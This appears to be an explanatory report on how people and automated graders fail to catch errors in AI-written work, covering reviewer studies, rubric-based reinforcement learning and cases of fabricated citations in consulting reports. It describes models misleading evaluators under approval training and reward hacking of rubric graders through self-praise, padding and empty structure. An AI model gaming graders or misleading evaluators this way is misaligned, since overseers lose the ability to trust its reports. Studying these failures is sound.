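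When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct instead, correctness improved and the models misled evaluators far less often. This fits the earlier arithmetic, in which a model's incentive to be right is only as large as the sensitivity of the review used to reward it. But both tasks had definite answers, and the models were much smaller than today's. A stronger model may make fewer mistakes, but this experiment doesn't show whether people would find the remaining ones.

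In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), training on approval raised the share of responses with a perfect rating to more than 80%. On a set of marketplace tasks, it also increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). In the human study in *RLHS* (2025), also set in a marketplace, people rated a model again with hindsight, and satisfaction with the model trained on immediate approval fell significantly.

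### Doctors and AI-drafted messages

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested 20 primary-care doctors from the Baltimore–Washington area in a simulation, which Medical Economics described in *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. Each doctor reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients and could edit them before "sending" them. Four drafts contained serious errors. One misspelt the name of a medicine, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, one missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and one treated a child's diabetic emergency as a stomach bug.

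PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* found that 20 doctors missed an average of two-thirds of the four errors in AI-generated drafts. At least 13 doctors missed each error, and only one corrected all four. Even if the doctors had passed every sound draft, their sensitivity would have been at most 1 − 0.67 = 0.33. That is close to the upper limit of 0.35 for the Gujarat pollution auditors under the old rules, although the doctors had no client to please.

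Between seven and nine doctors sent each faulty draft without changing a word, so at least four others must have edited each draft but left the error in. Those who made edits had presumably read some of the draft without seeing the problem. The unedited drafts are harder to interpret, because the doctors who sent them may have skimmed them or may have read them carefully and found nothing wrong. Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% considered the drafts safe to use.

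Biro and colleagues suggest that the sound drafts may have made the doctors less vigilant. Dratsch and colleagues deliberately built up confidence in AI suggestions in an experiment described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Experience reduced the effect of wrong suggestions but did not remove it. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong, while inexperienced ones fell from 80% to 20%.

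Human review can work much better than this. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical notes, cites evidence that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. One likely reason is that a doctor who has just seen the patient knows what the note should contain, whereas the patients in Biro's study were fictitious. If this explanation is right, reviewers of AI drafts will do best when they already know the facts and worst when the draft is their main source for them.

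### Experts grading an AI's grades

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) measured how well experts reject bad AI judgements and how often they reject good ones. Twelve people with teaching experience, recruited from universities in Taiwan, watched 12 teaching videos and scored each on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI's scores and reasons, rated their agreement with each from 1 to 5, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had planted errors by moving some of the AI's scores by at least two points, and kept 26 of these errors after dropping unclear cases. The experts knew that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had changed its scores.

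The experts disagreed (a rating of 1 or 2) with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct AI scores. If any rating above 2 counts as a pass, they passed 90% of the correct scores and 56% of the errors, a sensitivity of 0.34. They caught 29% of the errors that were two points out and 55% of those that were four points out. They were somewhat better at spotting undeserved praise (51%) than undeserved criticism (40%).

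These figures may make the experts look better than they are, because Dong and colleagues kept only planted errors that a viewer could verify from the video. Mistakes in the videos were sometimes harder to catch. One biology video placed the copying of DNA at the wrong stage of cell division, and all 12 experts accepted the explanation when rating it without AI help. One said they didn't know enough to judge. The AI flagged the mistake, so a fallible AI reviewer can still help people see something they would otherwise miss.

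In almost all of these cases, people checked the work but didn't notice the errors. Dong and colleagues also report that the experts seldom changed their own scores, even when they had marked the AI's score as wrong. They revised 21% of their scores when the AI's score was a planted error and 17% when it was correct. The experts had given their own scores before they saw the AI's, so keeping them when the AI was wrong was often the right response, not a sign that they had noticed a fault and let it pass.

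### Noticing a fault and approving anyway

An experiment by Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, comes closer to this third kind of failure. Fifty people from an online panel compared pairs of AI answers and chose the better one, as paid raters do when developers train models on human preferences. They then had to justify their choice, but in four cases per person, the page showed the answer they had rejected under a heading that labeled it as the one they had selected.

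Participants did not object to 91% of the 200 swaps. One participant had chosen a sensible account of why Lucifer is called the morning star, but praised the rejected answer, which describes Lucifer as a planet, as "specific and accurate" when shown it instead. In other cases, participants did not report a swap, but their justifications described the answer they had actually chosen.

Nine participants did not object to any of their four swaps but described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. They may have noticed at the time and decided it wasn't worth mentioning, or they may have worked it out only when the questionnaire made them think back. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations. The swap was also a fault in the rating process, not an error that participants had to find in a document.

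Eser, Gozin and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing*, used AI to draft the summaries of animal and laboratory studies that companies submit to the US Food and Drug Administration when they want to begin testing a drug in people. The source material for one application ran to 18,870 pages. The AI produced the first drafts in 3.7 hours, while the researchers estimated that human writers would need about 100 hours. One experienced regulatory writer then scored the drafts on seven qualities, and a panel of experts described the drafts' faults in more detail.

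The drafts scored above 89% for correctness, but their toxicology sections scored 32% and 59% for completeness in the two applications. About a third of the summaries left out essential parts of a study's design, such as the number of animals in each group, and all of them omitted a required analysis of the doses the animals received. Yet the drafts were three to five times as long as expert-written ones, so a reviewer who took length as a sign of thoroughness would have been misled.

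Eser and colleagues reported no critical errors, which they had defined in advance as errors likely to change how a regulator interprets a drug's safety, efficacy or compliance. One of their two examples was omitting the mandatory dose analysis, which the AI did every time. The other was an incorrect statement about the highest dose that causes no observed harm, and the experts found that the AI had assigned such doses to test-tube studies, where they don't belong.

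The panel may have thought that these particular lapses would not change a regulator's conclusions. It said that no single error would necessarily prevent acceptance, but that the faults together required an expert's intervention. Nobody submitted the drafts, and the paper describes their faults openly. Still, the clean verdict is hard to reconcile with the definition, and four of the eight authors worked for the company that sells the software. Here people recorded a fault and then reached a summary judgement that doesn't reflect it. The study provides no detection rate, because nobody had an independent list of everything wrong with the drafts.

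The assessor found the omissions by knowing what such a summary must contain and working through detailed criteria. For a reader without such a list, nothing on the page shows what is missing. Automated reviewers have the same difficulty. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in psychology papers, and the seven that every system missed were all omissions.

### Getting reviewers to look

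Few experiments distinguish people who didn't check an AI answer from people who checked it and missed the error. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of people using AI answers and separated three possible measures. Scepticism is realising that an answer may need checking, verification is checking it, and reliance is letting it affect the decision. By the paper's classification, all 18 studies examined reliance, six examined verification and only two examined scepticism. When a study didn't examine verification, there is usually no way to know whether a participant who accepted a wrong answer tried to check it.

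An experiment on auditors is more relevant, though AI had not written the material. The auditors received a data analysis that contained a warning sign of fraud and had to decide whether more work was needed. AlphaGalileo's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests* reports that 54% of those who had developed the analysis themselves pursued the warning, compared with 26% of those who had inherited it. Building the analysis may have made people more alert, or just helped them understand what the warning meant. Anyone who reviews an AI draft is, like the auditors who inherited the analysis, checking work they did not produce.

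Who reviewers think did the work may also affect how well they check it. In 2026 the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) asked more than 1,200 human-resources and finance professionals to assess a document with several errors. BCG told some that it came from a human employee and others that it came from an AI tool or a named "AI employee". Everyone saw the same errors, so a difference in how many they found would have to come from the label. Fortune (2026) reports that BCG's researchers warned against treating AI tools as employees. *AI Framing and Review Behavior*, the registered plan for what appears to be the same experiment, lists error detection among its main outcomes.

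Warning people that AI makes mistakes has had little effect. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which a warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how much medical students followed its diagnostic advice. In BCG's 2023 experiment with its own consultants, those using GPT-4 on a business problem beyond its abilities performed 23% worse than those working without it. The BCG Henderson Institute reports that even participants warned about wrong answers did not challenge them.

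More specific help seems to work better. Blanchard and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong answers when the AI cited sources, which make checking easier. Explanations alone could make people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail also helped people find its errors, though there are few studies of this.

The wording of a prompt to think critically can also affect how many errors people miss. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) gave people AI-written plans and drafts, some with planted errors, and varied the prompt. Participants prompted about assumptions missed the fewest errors, and those given a "what if" prompt missed the most. The difference was statistically significant but modest.

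People who check AI output may do so by asking the AI itself. MIT Sloan describes a study of 72 BCG consultants who used GPT-4 to recommend which of a fictitious company's clothing brands to invest in. Many asked the model to clarify or justify its suggestions, and it responded with a range of persuasive tactics. Its answers were not independent evidence, because the same model had made the suggestions.

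*From Process to Evidence* (2026) points out that a lawyer who must review an AI-drafted court filing rarely knows where the tool tends to fail, so she can't tell whether to spend an hour checking the quotations or looking for a missing precedent. Her certificate shows that she reviewed the filing, but not whether her review was likely to find errors. Legal experiments don't yet fill this gap. A trial described in Minnesota Law Magazine's *Research Insights* (2026) tested law students on fairly structured tasks, mainly to study how AI affects legal reasoning.

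### Ability to check and willingness to check

Participants in most of these experiments knew their job was to judge. Biro's doctors had agreed to review drafts, the teaching experts were told to verify what they saw, and Wen and colleagues paid extra for correct verdicts. The county officer has no such instructions or bonus. These experiments are therefore a much better measure of whether people can check than of whether they will check at work.

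These experiments are especially poor at measuring how often people knowingly pass faulty work. A school principal may overlook a weak lesson because she needs the teacher's goodwill, and a manager may sign a doubtful report because the deadline is tonight. Participants who will never meet the author and can go home after the last document have hardly any reason to let a fault pass. The behaviour is rare in the laboratory, but that is no evidence that it is rare in workplaces.

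People at work may catch a smaller or larger share of errors than people in these experiments. Participants were asked to look for errors, and people presumably find fewer when nobody asks. Errors were also unusually common in the experiments, where 4 of the doctors' 18 drafts and 12 of the radiologists' last 40 suggestions were faulty. Reviewers who see one error a month may be less alert. But a doctor at work can check the patient's record, call a colleague or remember last week's appointment, and has more reason to be careful because a mistake could hurt someone.

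Professionals at work can also decline to use the draft. At a large New York health system, 75 health professionals used 19.4% of the AI drafts they received, according to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025). If they tended to discard bad drafts, fewer errors reached patients than the simulation would suggest, but most of the unused drafts were for messages that nobody answered.

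To measure willingness, researchers would have to plant errors in ordinary work, as in the proposed test of Meyer and Rowan's theory. Planting errors in messages to real patients would be dangerous unless someone reliably intercepted every faulty reply. A county could more safely plant them in emergency plans if it withdrew the faulty plans before filing them.

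## Experiments on automated graders

In one 2026 experiment, a language model graded about a million answers that another model had written to medical questions (12,519 questions, 16 answers to each, five times over). That is far more than people could have graded. Any mistake such a grader makes consistently can spread through training.

### From a rubric to a reward

Open-ended work has no answer key, so developers commonly attach a rubric to each prompt. Every criterion has a weight, positive for something the answer should contain and negative for a fault. The grader reads the answer and marks each criterion as met or not met. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, calculate the reward as

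score = (weight of desired features present + weight of listed faults absent) / total weight

which runs from 0 to 1. For the warehouse plan, a grader might mark a short rubric like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Grader's mark | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows an assembly point | 3 | Present | 3 |
| Gives a night-time emergency number | 2 | Present | 2 |
| Explains how to handle a leak of each solvent | 3 | Missing | 0 |
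| Fault: contains out-of-date contact details | 2 | None found | 2 |

The plan scores 7 out of 10, which is too high. The grader wrongly accepts the contact details because nothing on the page shows that the man has retired, an error that a better-informed grader would correct. The grader is right that the plan shows an assembly point, but the criterion doesn't cover whether anyone could stand there, so fixing this problem requires a different rubric.

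During training, the model writes several answers to the same prompt. The algorithm then makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

### How training enlarges a bias

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, model the grader's score as

score = true quality + bias + noise

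Bias is whatever the grader systematically rewards apart from quality, and noise is random error. Known biases include favoring length, flattery and particular layouts, which are all features of a document's form.

Suppose a grader is biased toward plans that end with a statement that they are thorough, and adds 0.15 to their scores. A plan with a true quality of 0.60 that ends this way scores 0.75, which beats a plain plan with a true quality and score of 0.70.

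Suppose that 10% of the model's plans praise themselves at first, and that each round of training changes the share of each kind of plan in proportion to its score. The ratio of self-praising plans to plain ones then grows by a factor of 0.75/0.70, or about 7%, per round. Real algorithms use other rules but also shift the model toward higher-scoring plans.

| Rounds of training | Self-praising plans | Average true quality | Average bias | Average score |
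|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.690 | 0.015 | 0.705 |
| 32 | 50% | 0.650 | 0.075 | 0.725 |
| 64 | 90% | 0.610 | 0.135 | 0.745 |

The score rises throughout, although the plans are getting worse. The harm comes from bias that lets a model raise its score by changing how it writes. Noise does not build up in the same way, because a plan that is lucky in one round has no advantage in the next. A bias that added the same amount to every answer would do no harm, since training compares answers to the same prompt.

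With a real grader, nobody can observe true quality directly, and many biases operate at once. Wang and colleagues therefore added one known bias at a time. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on instruction-following tasks and health questions. One grader scored each answer against its rubric, and a second added 0.5 if the answer had a chosen feature: certain words, a blessing, a rigid layout or self-praise. They used the first grader's score, without the bonus, as their measure of quality.

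In six of the eight combinations of task and bias, the training score kept rising while the clean score stalled or fell. The two scores began to diverge between steps 68 and 478 of training. The divergence tended to begin sooner where the feature already occurred more often in good answers, possibly because training for quality also made the feature more common. In the other two combinations, the model did not exploit the bias, perhaps because it rarely produced the feature to begin with.

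Wang and colleagues then tested the health-trained models on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without an added bias, and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus. It still improved slightly with the bonuses for certain words and for blessings, to 44.4 and 43.2. The bonuses were large and artificial, so these results don't show how strong the biases of ordinary graders are.

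Wang and colleagues built an AI agent to detect when the two scores start to diverge, though they did not try to close the gap. The agent read the training logs without seeing the clean score, and its estimates were off by 20 steps on average, mostly because of one run. A developer could use such a warning to stop training. A second automated grader may help less than it seems. On a general benchmark where another language model picks the better answer, some of the damaged models' scores dropped little or not at all, perhaps because that grader had similar biases.

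### Grader errors and rubric gaps

Mahmoud and colleagues studied the biases graders already have. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, once with a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three leading models from different companies then regraded the answers. Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated what share, by weight, of the criteria the training grader had just begun to credit were rejected by all three models.

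| New credits the panel rejected | Weak grader | Stronger grader |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Before training, the weak grader agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of criteria for the model's medical answers. That figure would have poorly predicted the grader's performance during training. An answer can gain credit on a criterion because it improved or because the grader made a mistake, and training favours both. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise of about 25 percentage points on the medical questions.

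Both graders made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions. They credited answers that met only part of a requirement, inferred statements the answers had not made, or accepted an answer on the right topic in place of the exact claim. The stronger grader made about a seventh as many of these mistakes.

The stronger grader did not make up for what the rubrics left out. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel of three judges to compare answers from the medical model trained with that grader against the untrained model's. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it did not. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The average answer grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

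This probably happened because the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for what they included. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that require the grader to verify correctness carried 3.6%. Listing the facts an answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could be wrong or bloated. HealthBench's rubrics, which physicians wrote, give 22.5% of their weight to criteria about errors and other unwanted content, compared with 8.6% in the training rubrics. Training lowered overall quality by only 0.24 points on HealthBench's questions, but by 1.02 on the researchers' own.

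That comparison fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because nobody retrained the model with rebalanced rubrics. When judging without a rubric, the panel also had instructions to mark down long answers containing several errors, which may have widened the gap. The panel members are language models, although they agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with one another.

### Scores that rise after quality has peaked

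In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 8 billion parameters with a cheap grader. Every 20 steps, they tested the models on questions from other collections, using both the cheap grader and a stronger one that cost 20 times as much.

At first the two scores rose together. On hard medical questions, the stronger grader's score for the largest model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the weaker grader's score kept rising to 72%. The gap widened from 29 to 44 percentage points. On science questions, the stronger grader's score fell about 22 points from its peak. If the weaker grader had only been too generous by a fixed amount, its score would have started falling when the stronger grader's did.

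The model's late answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists. Every late answer to a science question ran to the maximum length. These answers were well-formed by the rubric's standard but had little content.

The sensitivity formula works for single criteria as well as whole documents. Late in training, the stronger grader judged that the science answers met 50.4% of the criteria. The weaker grader passed another 37.3%, about three-quarters of the criteria the stronger one rejected. If the stronger grader was right, the weaker grader's sensitivity was at most 0.25.

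The remedy was to ignore a random share of each rubric's criteria at every step, so that no shortcut earned a reward every time. The table gives the results for the largest model, in percent and percentage points.

| | Medical, full rubric | Medical, about half dropped | Science, full rubric | Science, about half dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best score from the stronger grader | 31.2 | 31.5 | 67.5 | 69.8 |
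| Average from the stronger grader, steps 400–600 | 28.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 57.4 |
| Average gap between graders, steps 400–600 | 40.3 | 38.4 | 37.2 | 29.5 |

Dropping criteria mostly slowed the decline and barely raised the peak. A developer who stopped at the peak would get much of the same benefit, but couldn't tell from the cheap grader when to stop. The remaining gap is large. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers worked less well than leaving the rubric unchanged, perhaps because it concentrated the reward on the criteria the model was already exploiting.

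### Testing rubrics before training

Models wrote many of the rubrics used in this research, and a model-written rubric can reward an unsupported answer. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ImpossibleRubrics*, built 169 tasks that require a conclusion the supplied evidence cannot support. One task is to give the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, but the documents report no prevention trials. A model-written rubric treated the lack of trials as proof that the probability was zero. An answer of 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, and an answer explaining that the evidence does not give this probability scored 36.

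Eleven models wrote rubrics for 150 of these tasks. For each rubric, another model wrote an answer designed to score as highly as possible. The rubric failed if a separate checker found that this answer went beyond the evidence and it still scored at least as well as an honest one. Failure rates ranged from 8% to 26%. On 45 tasks selected because at least two of three rubric writers had already failed on them, the rates were 36% to 98%. Rubrics that followed a prepared statement of what the evidence allowed never failed on those 45 tasks, so good rubrics for them are possible, at least against this attack.

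Adding an instruction to reward faithful use of the evidence lowered the failure rate on the 45 tasks for all three models given it, from 67% to 49% in the clearest case. The rate also depended on the checker. When Qin and colleagues changed only the checker and kept the rubrics, answers and scores fixed, it was 33%, 67% or 76%. They trained no models, so these rates show how often a rubric leaves an opening for an unsupported answer. Trained models might find such openings more or less often.

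Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, find and repair such openings before training starts. One AI agent writes a poor answer that meets every criterion, another confirms the fault, and a third revises the rubric so that the answer loses marks. After up to seven rounds, the rubrics gave the better of two answers the higher score 77.1% of the time, up from 70.1%. Describing possible faults without writing the bad answers raised this only to 71.7%. The rubrics barely grew, so the gain came from better criteria.

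The researchers then used these rubrics to train three small models, which outperformed models trained with other automatically written rubrics in 13 of 15 comparisons. They did not compare the training grader's scores with a stronger grader's during training, so it is unclear whether repaired rubrics prevent the late decline seen in the dropout experiment or only delay it.

### Errors that leave nothing on the page

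Automated reviewers of finished documents also miss errors. In the planted-error experiment mentioned earlier, Litvak put ten errors into each of ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several general-purpose models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system found 71 of the 100 errors, the worst found 30, and all the systems together found 93. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, so the gain came from differences between systems. In a second experiment, which planted errors in papers from eight fields, the best result was similar, at 71.6%.

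The systems that found more errors generally made more comments, and the best one made 512 on the ten papers. Nobody checked how many of those comments were right. The experiment therefore measures how often reviewers miss errors but not how often they object to sound work, and sensitivity depends on both. Litvak also checked only some of the planted errors by hand.

The seven errors that no system found were the omissions mentioned earlier. In one paper, Litvak deleted the disclosures about preregistration (recording a study's plan in advance) and the statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without them, a reader cannot rule out that the authors tried many analyses and published the most flattering results.

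An omission contradicts nothing, so it can be harder to spot than an inserted error, which may conflict with a table, another sentence or something the reviewer knows. Headings and standard parts also satisfy a reviewer's most obvious expectations. A warehouse plan could have every required section and no false sentences, yet never mention the solvent drums in the yard. Litvak cites a benchmark on which models did badly at spotting deleted passages even when they had the original.

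A rubric can help, as detailed criteria helped the assessor of the drug-application summaries, but only with the items it lists. If the rubric omits the drums in the yard, the model's output loses no points for leaving them out. The model can also gain points by supplying something the rubric requires, whether or not it is true, as with the probability for ivermectin.

### Where the criteria come from

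Ideally, the people who write a rubric know which omissions matter. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that 262 physicians contributed to HealthBench and 182 legal and financial professionals to a similar benchmark. It also describes a study in which replacing model-written criteria with experts' criteria made automated graders about 27% more accurate.

Expert rubrics are expensive and slow to write. Each expert earned between $44 and $74 per task for writing a reference answer and a set of criteria for *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of legal tasks. Preparing 20 financial scenarios for *FinEvo-Bench* (2026), including the case files and rubrics, took about 1,200 hours. The money and time required encourage developers to look for standards in existing documents.

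In *FinProBench*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) identified conventions in 1,723 real documents from 57 financial occupations. A language model listed the features of each document, and the researchers kept those that appeared in at least 60% of the documents they analysed for an occupation. One convention is that brokers' research reports always include a section on risks.

The frequency of a feature shows what a profession usually does, but not whether it does so because the feature works or because everyone expects it. Meyer and Rowan's theory predicts that documents from one field will share many features because they are expected. A rubric built the same way from emergency plans that counties had approved would probably require a map, a signature and a list of telephone numbers. It would not test whether anyone answers those numbers, because the approved plans don't record that.

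The researchers looked for criteria that are hard to satisfy superficially, such as a requirement that the parts of an investment return add up to the total within 0.3 percentage points. But a document can be internally consistent and still rest on a bad forecast. They also tested whether each rubric could distinguish a professional's document from a deliberately degraded one. They used the rubrics to compare AI systems and did not train a model on them.

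### How benchmarks grade professional work

OpenAI's benchmark, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), relies on professionals' judgement instead. It contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as forecasting a shop's revenue or redesigning a factory layout. For 220 of them, experienced members of the occupation compared an AI's work with a human professional's without knowing which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and the experts had the source files, so they could check a good deal of the substance.

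The experts also considered structure, style and appearance. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors. OpenAI then gave it a long prompt, mostly about layout, that told it to turn each page into an image and look for cut-off text, and its win rate rose by 5 percentage points. Some of the earlier errors would have bothered any reader, since more than half of its PDF files had contained stray black squares. The other leading models lost most often for not following instructions, so the experts were clearly not judging by appearance alone.

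Two experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, and an automated grader that OpenAI trained to imitate them agreed with them 66% of the time. Such a grader learns to weigh form and substance as the experts did. A win rate also measures quality relative to the human's document, so if professionals in some field routinely produce well-formed but unsound plans, an AI can match them by doing the same. None of the graders had to use the work they preferred, for example by running a shop based on a forecast.

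Several benchmarks from 2026 put more weight on facts. In *LifeSearch* (2026), which grades research reports on everyday and professional questions, about 40% of the 4,014 criteria specify a number, an event or a named document. FinEvo-Bench penalises fabricated or unsupported data, and its published example has 27 criteria about the task and five about the quality of the report. Spreadsheets can be checked even more strictly. The checker that *RubricCraft* (2026) uses for comparison passes a workbook only if every target cell matches a reference copy and at least 99.8% of the cells that should stay the same are unchanged. The experiment left out 24 charting tasks because the checker can only compare cells.

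None of these studies traced a profession's tolerance for ceremonial work all the way into an AI model, so that transfer is still an inference. Each step is plausible: some professions accept documents for their form, researchers derive grading criteria from accepted documents or from professionals' preferences, and training strengthens whatever the criteria reward. But the physicians' rubrics in HealthBench penalised errors more than the training rubrics did. Professionals may be stricter when they write benchmark criteria than they are at work, where objecting can take time or lose them goodwill.

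An experiment could settle the question for emergency plans. Researchers would train one model on criteria drawn from plans that officials had approved, and another on criteria drawn from plans that had worked in unannounced drills. Both models would then write plans for new sites, and the researchers would test those plans in drills. If officials approved the first model's plans as often as the second's, but the first model's plans failed more drills, the first model would have learned the profession's standard.

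## AI-written documents in use: cases, surveys and counts

Unlike researchers running an experiment, who know where the errors are, people at work don't know about an error until somebody finds it. The best-known faults in AI-written documents are therefore those that a reader noticed and a newspaper reported. Useful points of comparison between these cases are which reviews the document had passed, what was wrong with it, who found the fault, and how long that took.

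### Two reports for governments

In July 2025 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a 237-page report on its use of automated penalties in the welfare system. The consulting firm Deloitte had written it for AU$440,000 (about US$290,000). According to the Associated Press article *Deloitte to partially refund Australian govt for AI errors in report*, Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, found up to 20 errors, including references to academic papers that do not exist and an invented quotation from a federal court judge. If any official looked up the references before the department accepted and published the report, that check failed.

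Rudge barely had to check anything to spot the first error, a book attributed to Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at his own university. He had never heard of the book, and its title was outside her field. A reader who didn't know her work would have seen an ordinary reference, although anyone could have searched for the title.

The Australian Financial Review reported the errors in late August, a month or two after publication, according to *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (Paoli, 2025). In October the department published a corrected version, which disclosed that Deloitte had used a language model, and Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee.

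Both Deloitte and the department said the corrections left the report's substance and recommendations unchanged. Rudge thought Deloitte's writers had cited his colleagues' work without reading it, as "tokens of legitimacy". If the recommendations stand equally well without the references, the references were a formality. The recommendations may still be right, since Deloitte may have based them on its examination of the department's computer systems. But Rudge considered the invented quotation more serious, because the report was in effect an audit of whether the department was obeying the law.

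In the second case, the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador paid Deloitte nearly $1.6 million, in eight instalments, for a 526-page report on its shortage of doctors and nurses. The province released the report in May 2025. Six months later a local news outlet, the Independent, found that it cited papers that do not exist and credited real researchers with work they had not done. One of them, the nursing professor Gail Tomblin Murphy, had worked with only three of her six supposed co-authors. Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*, quotes Deloitte's reply that it had used AI only to support a small number of citations and that correcting them would not affect the report's findings.

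That reply is harder to accept than the Australian one because The Independent found that Deloitte had drawn on made-up papers for its cost-effectiveness analyses. If so, those analyses need new evidence as well as corrected citations.

### Wellington's staffing report

A third Deloitte report had faults unrelated to citations. In August 2025 Matt Prosser, the new chief executive of Wellington City Council, commissioned Deloitte to look for savings. The report cost NZ$435,000, and the council released it on 25 November. Deloitte compared the council's staff per 1,000 households with a benchmark and concluded that the council had 330 more full-time staff than it should.

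RNZ's *Deloitte report suggests Wellington City Council has 330 more staff* (2025) shows that the Deloitte report had a mixed reception from the start. Prosser promised to assess everything in the report critically. The mayor, Andrew Little, said its findings on how the council managed contracts showed that change was needed. The Public Service Association, a union whose members stood to lose their jobs, attacked the report the same day. It objected that the benchmark ignored services, such as social housing, that many other councils do not provide. It also said Deloitte had warned in the fine print that its assumptions needed validating and that nobody should rely on them for decisions.

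The data errors came out later, and the dispute over them ran through August and September 2026. Wong reports in *Mayor* that Deloitte had double-counted current employees with vacant roles and relied on three-year-old figures from a lobby group, the Taxpayers' Union. According to council papers, Deloitte had also costed every employee at a full-time salary regardless of hours worked, overstated staff spending by $21.5 million, and assumed that any role with "project" in the title was a duplicate. A more accurate figure in the same papers was 284 excess staff, 14% below the original, with a warning that other assumptions might be wrong too.

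It is uncertain how many of these errors AI caused, since people with spreadsheets made similar ones long before language models existed. Little told a radio interviewer that AI had written "large chunks" of the report, but he did not say which. Deloitte says it uses AI tools where appropriate, requires a person to sign off any analysis, and is satisfied with the report's conclusions.

The case is therefore better evidence about reviewing than about AI. Nobody could have spotted the double-counting by reading the report, because a wrong total looks the same as a right one. But the council employed the people in question and could have compared Deloitte's figures with its own payroll. It published the comparison after most of a year, which a purely ceremonial reviewer would have had no reason to do.

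### Papers written to win business

Governments commissioned the first two reports and might have acted on them. Consulting firms also publish papers that no client ordered, mainly to show that they understand a subject. KPMG published one in October 2025 on how organisations were using AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), and withdrew it in June 2026. Constantin (2026), in *KPMG pulled its AI report after UBS, the NHS, and others said*, reports that the bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London had told the Financial Times that KPMG's accounts of their AI systems were wrong.

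InternetUA's *ШІ-галюцинації знищили важливе дослідження* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives the results of a check of the paper's 45 citations by GPTZero, which sells AI-text detection software. Only five citations pointed to genuine sources. Another 28 combined real organisations or articles with altered titles and invented details, and 12 were too vague to verify. KPMG had also described a chatbot at the airline Emirates that could change bookings by itself, but the chatbot was a 2023 mobile assistant that could not do this. GPTZero profits from publicity about AI errors, but UBS and the others had no such interest.

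Those organisations knew what systems they ran and could have contradicted KPMG the day the paper came out, but apparently none did so publicly for eight months. They may not have seen it, or may not have thought a correction worth the trouble. Few people read the paper closely, but according to GPTZero its false claims had meanwhile reached ChatGPT and Gemini, so it may have misinformed people who never opened it.

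PwC's case is similar but involves several papers. TechRadar's *PwC left red-faced after being caught using AI hallucinations and fake citations* dates them from 2024 to 2026 and lists fabricated citations and fake footnotes among their faults. The press exposed them in July 2026, so the oldest may have been public for about two years. The Irish Times' *PwC published ‘thought leadership’ reports marred by AI hallucinations* (2026) reports that the firm meant them to attract consulting work in the Middle East. A sales paper succeeds if it impresses a potential client enough to call, much as a corporate plan can reassure investors who never read its econometrics. Errors hurt the firm only if somebody notices them, though the damage can then be large.

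### Security certificates

Companies that buy business software often ask the seller for a SOC 2 report. To get one, the seller hires an accounting firm to test whether it has the security measures it claims. Delve, an American start-up, sold a service that helped companies get through this process quickly. In March 2026 a group of anonymous customers calling itself DeepDelver accused Delve of producing fake compliance.

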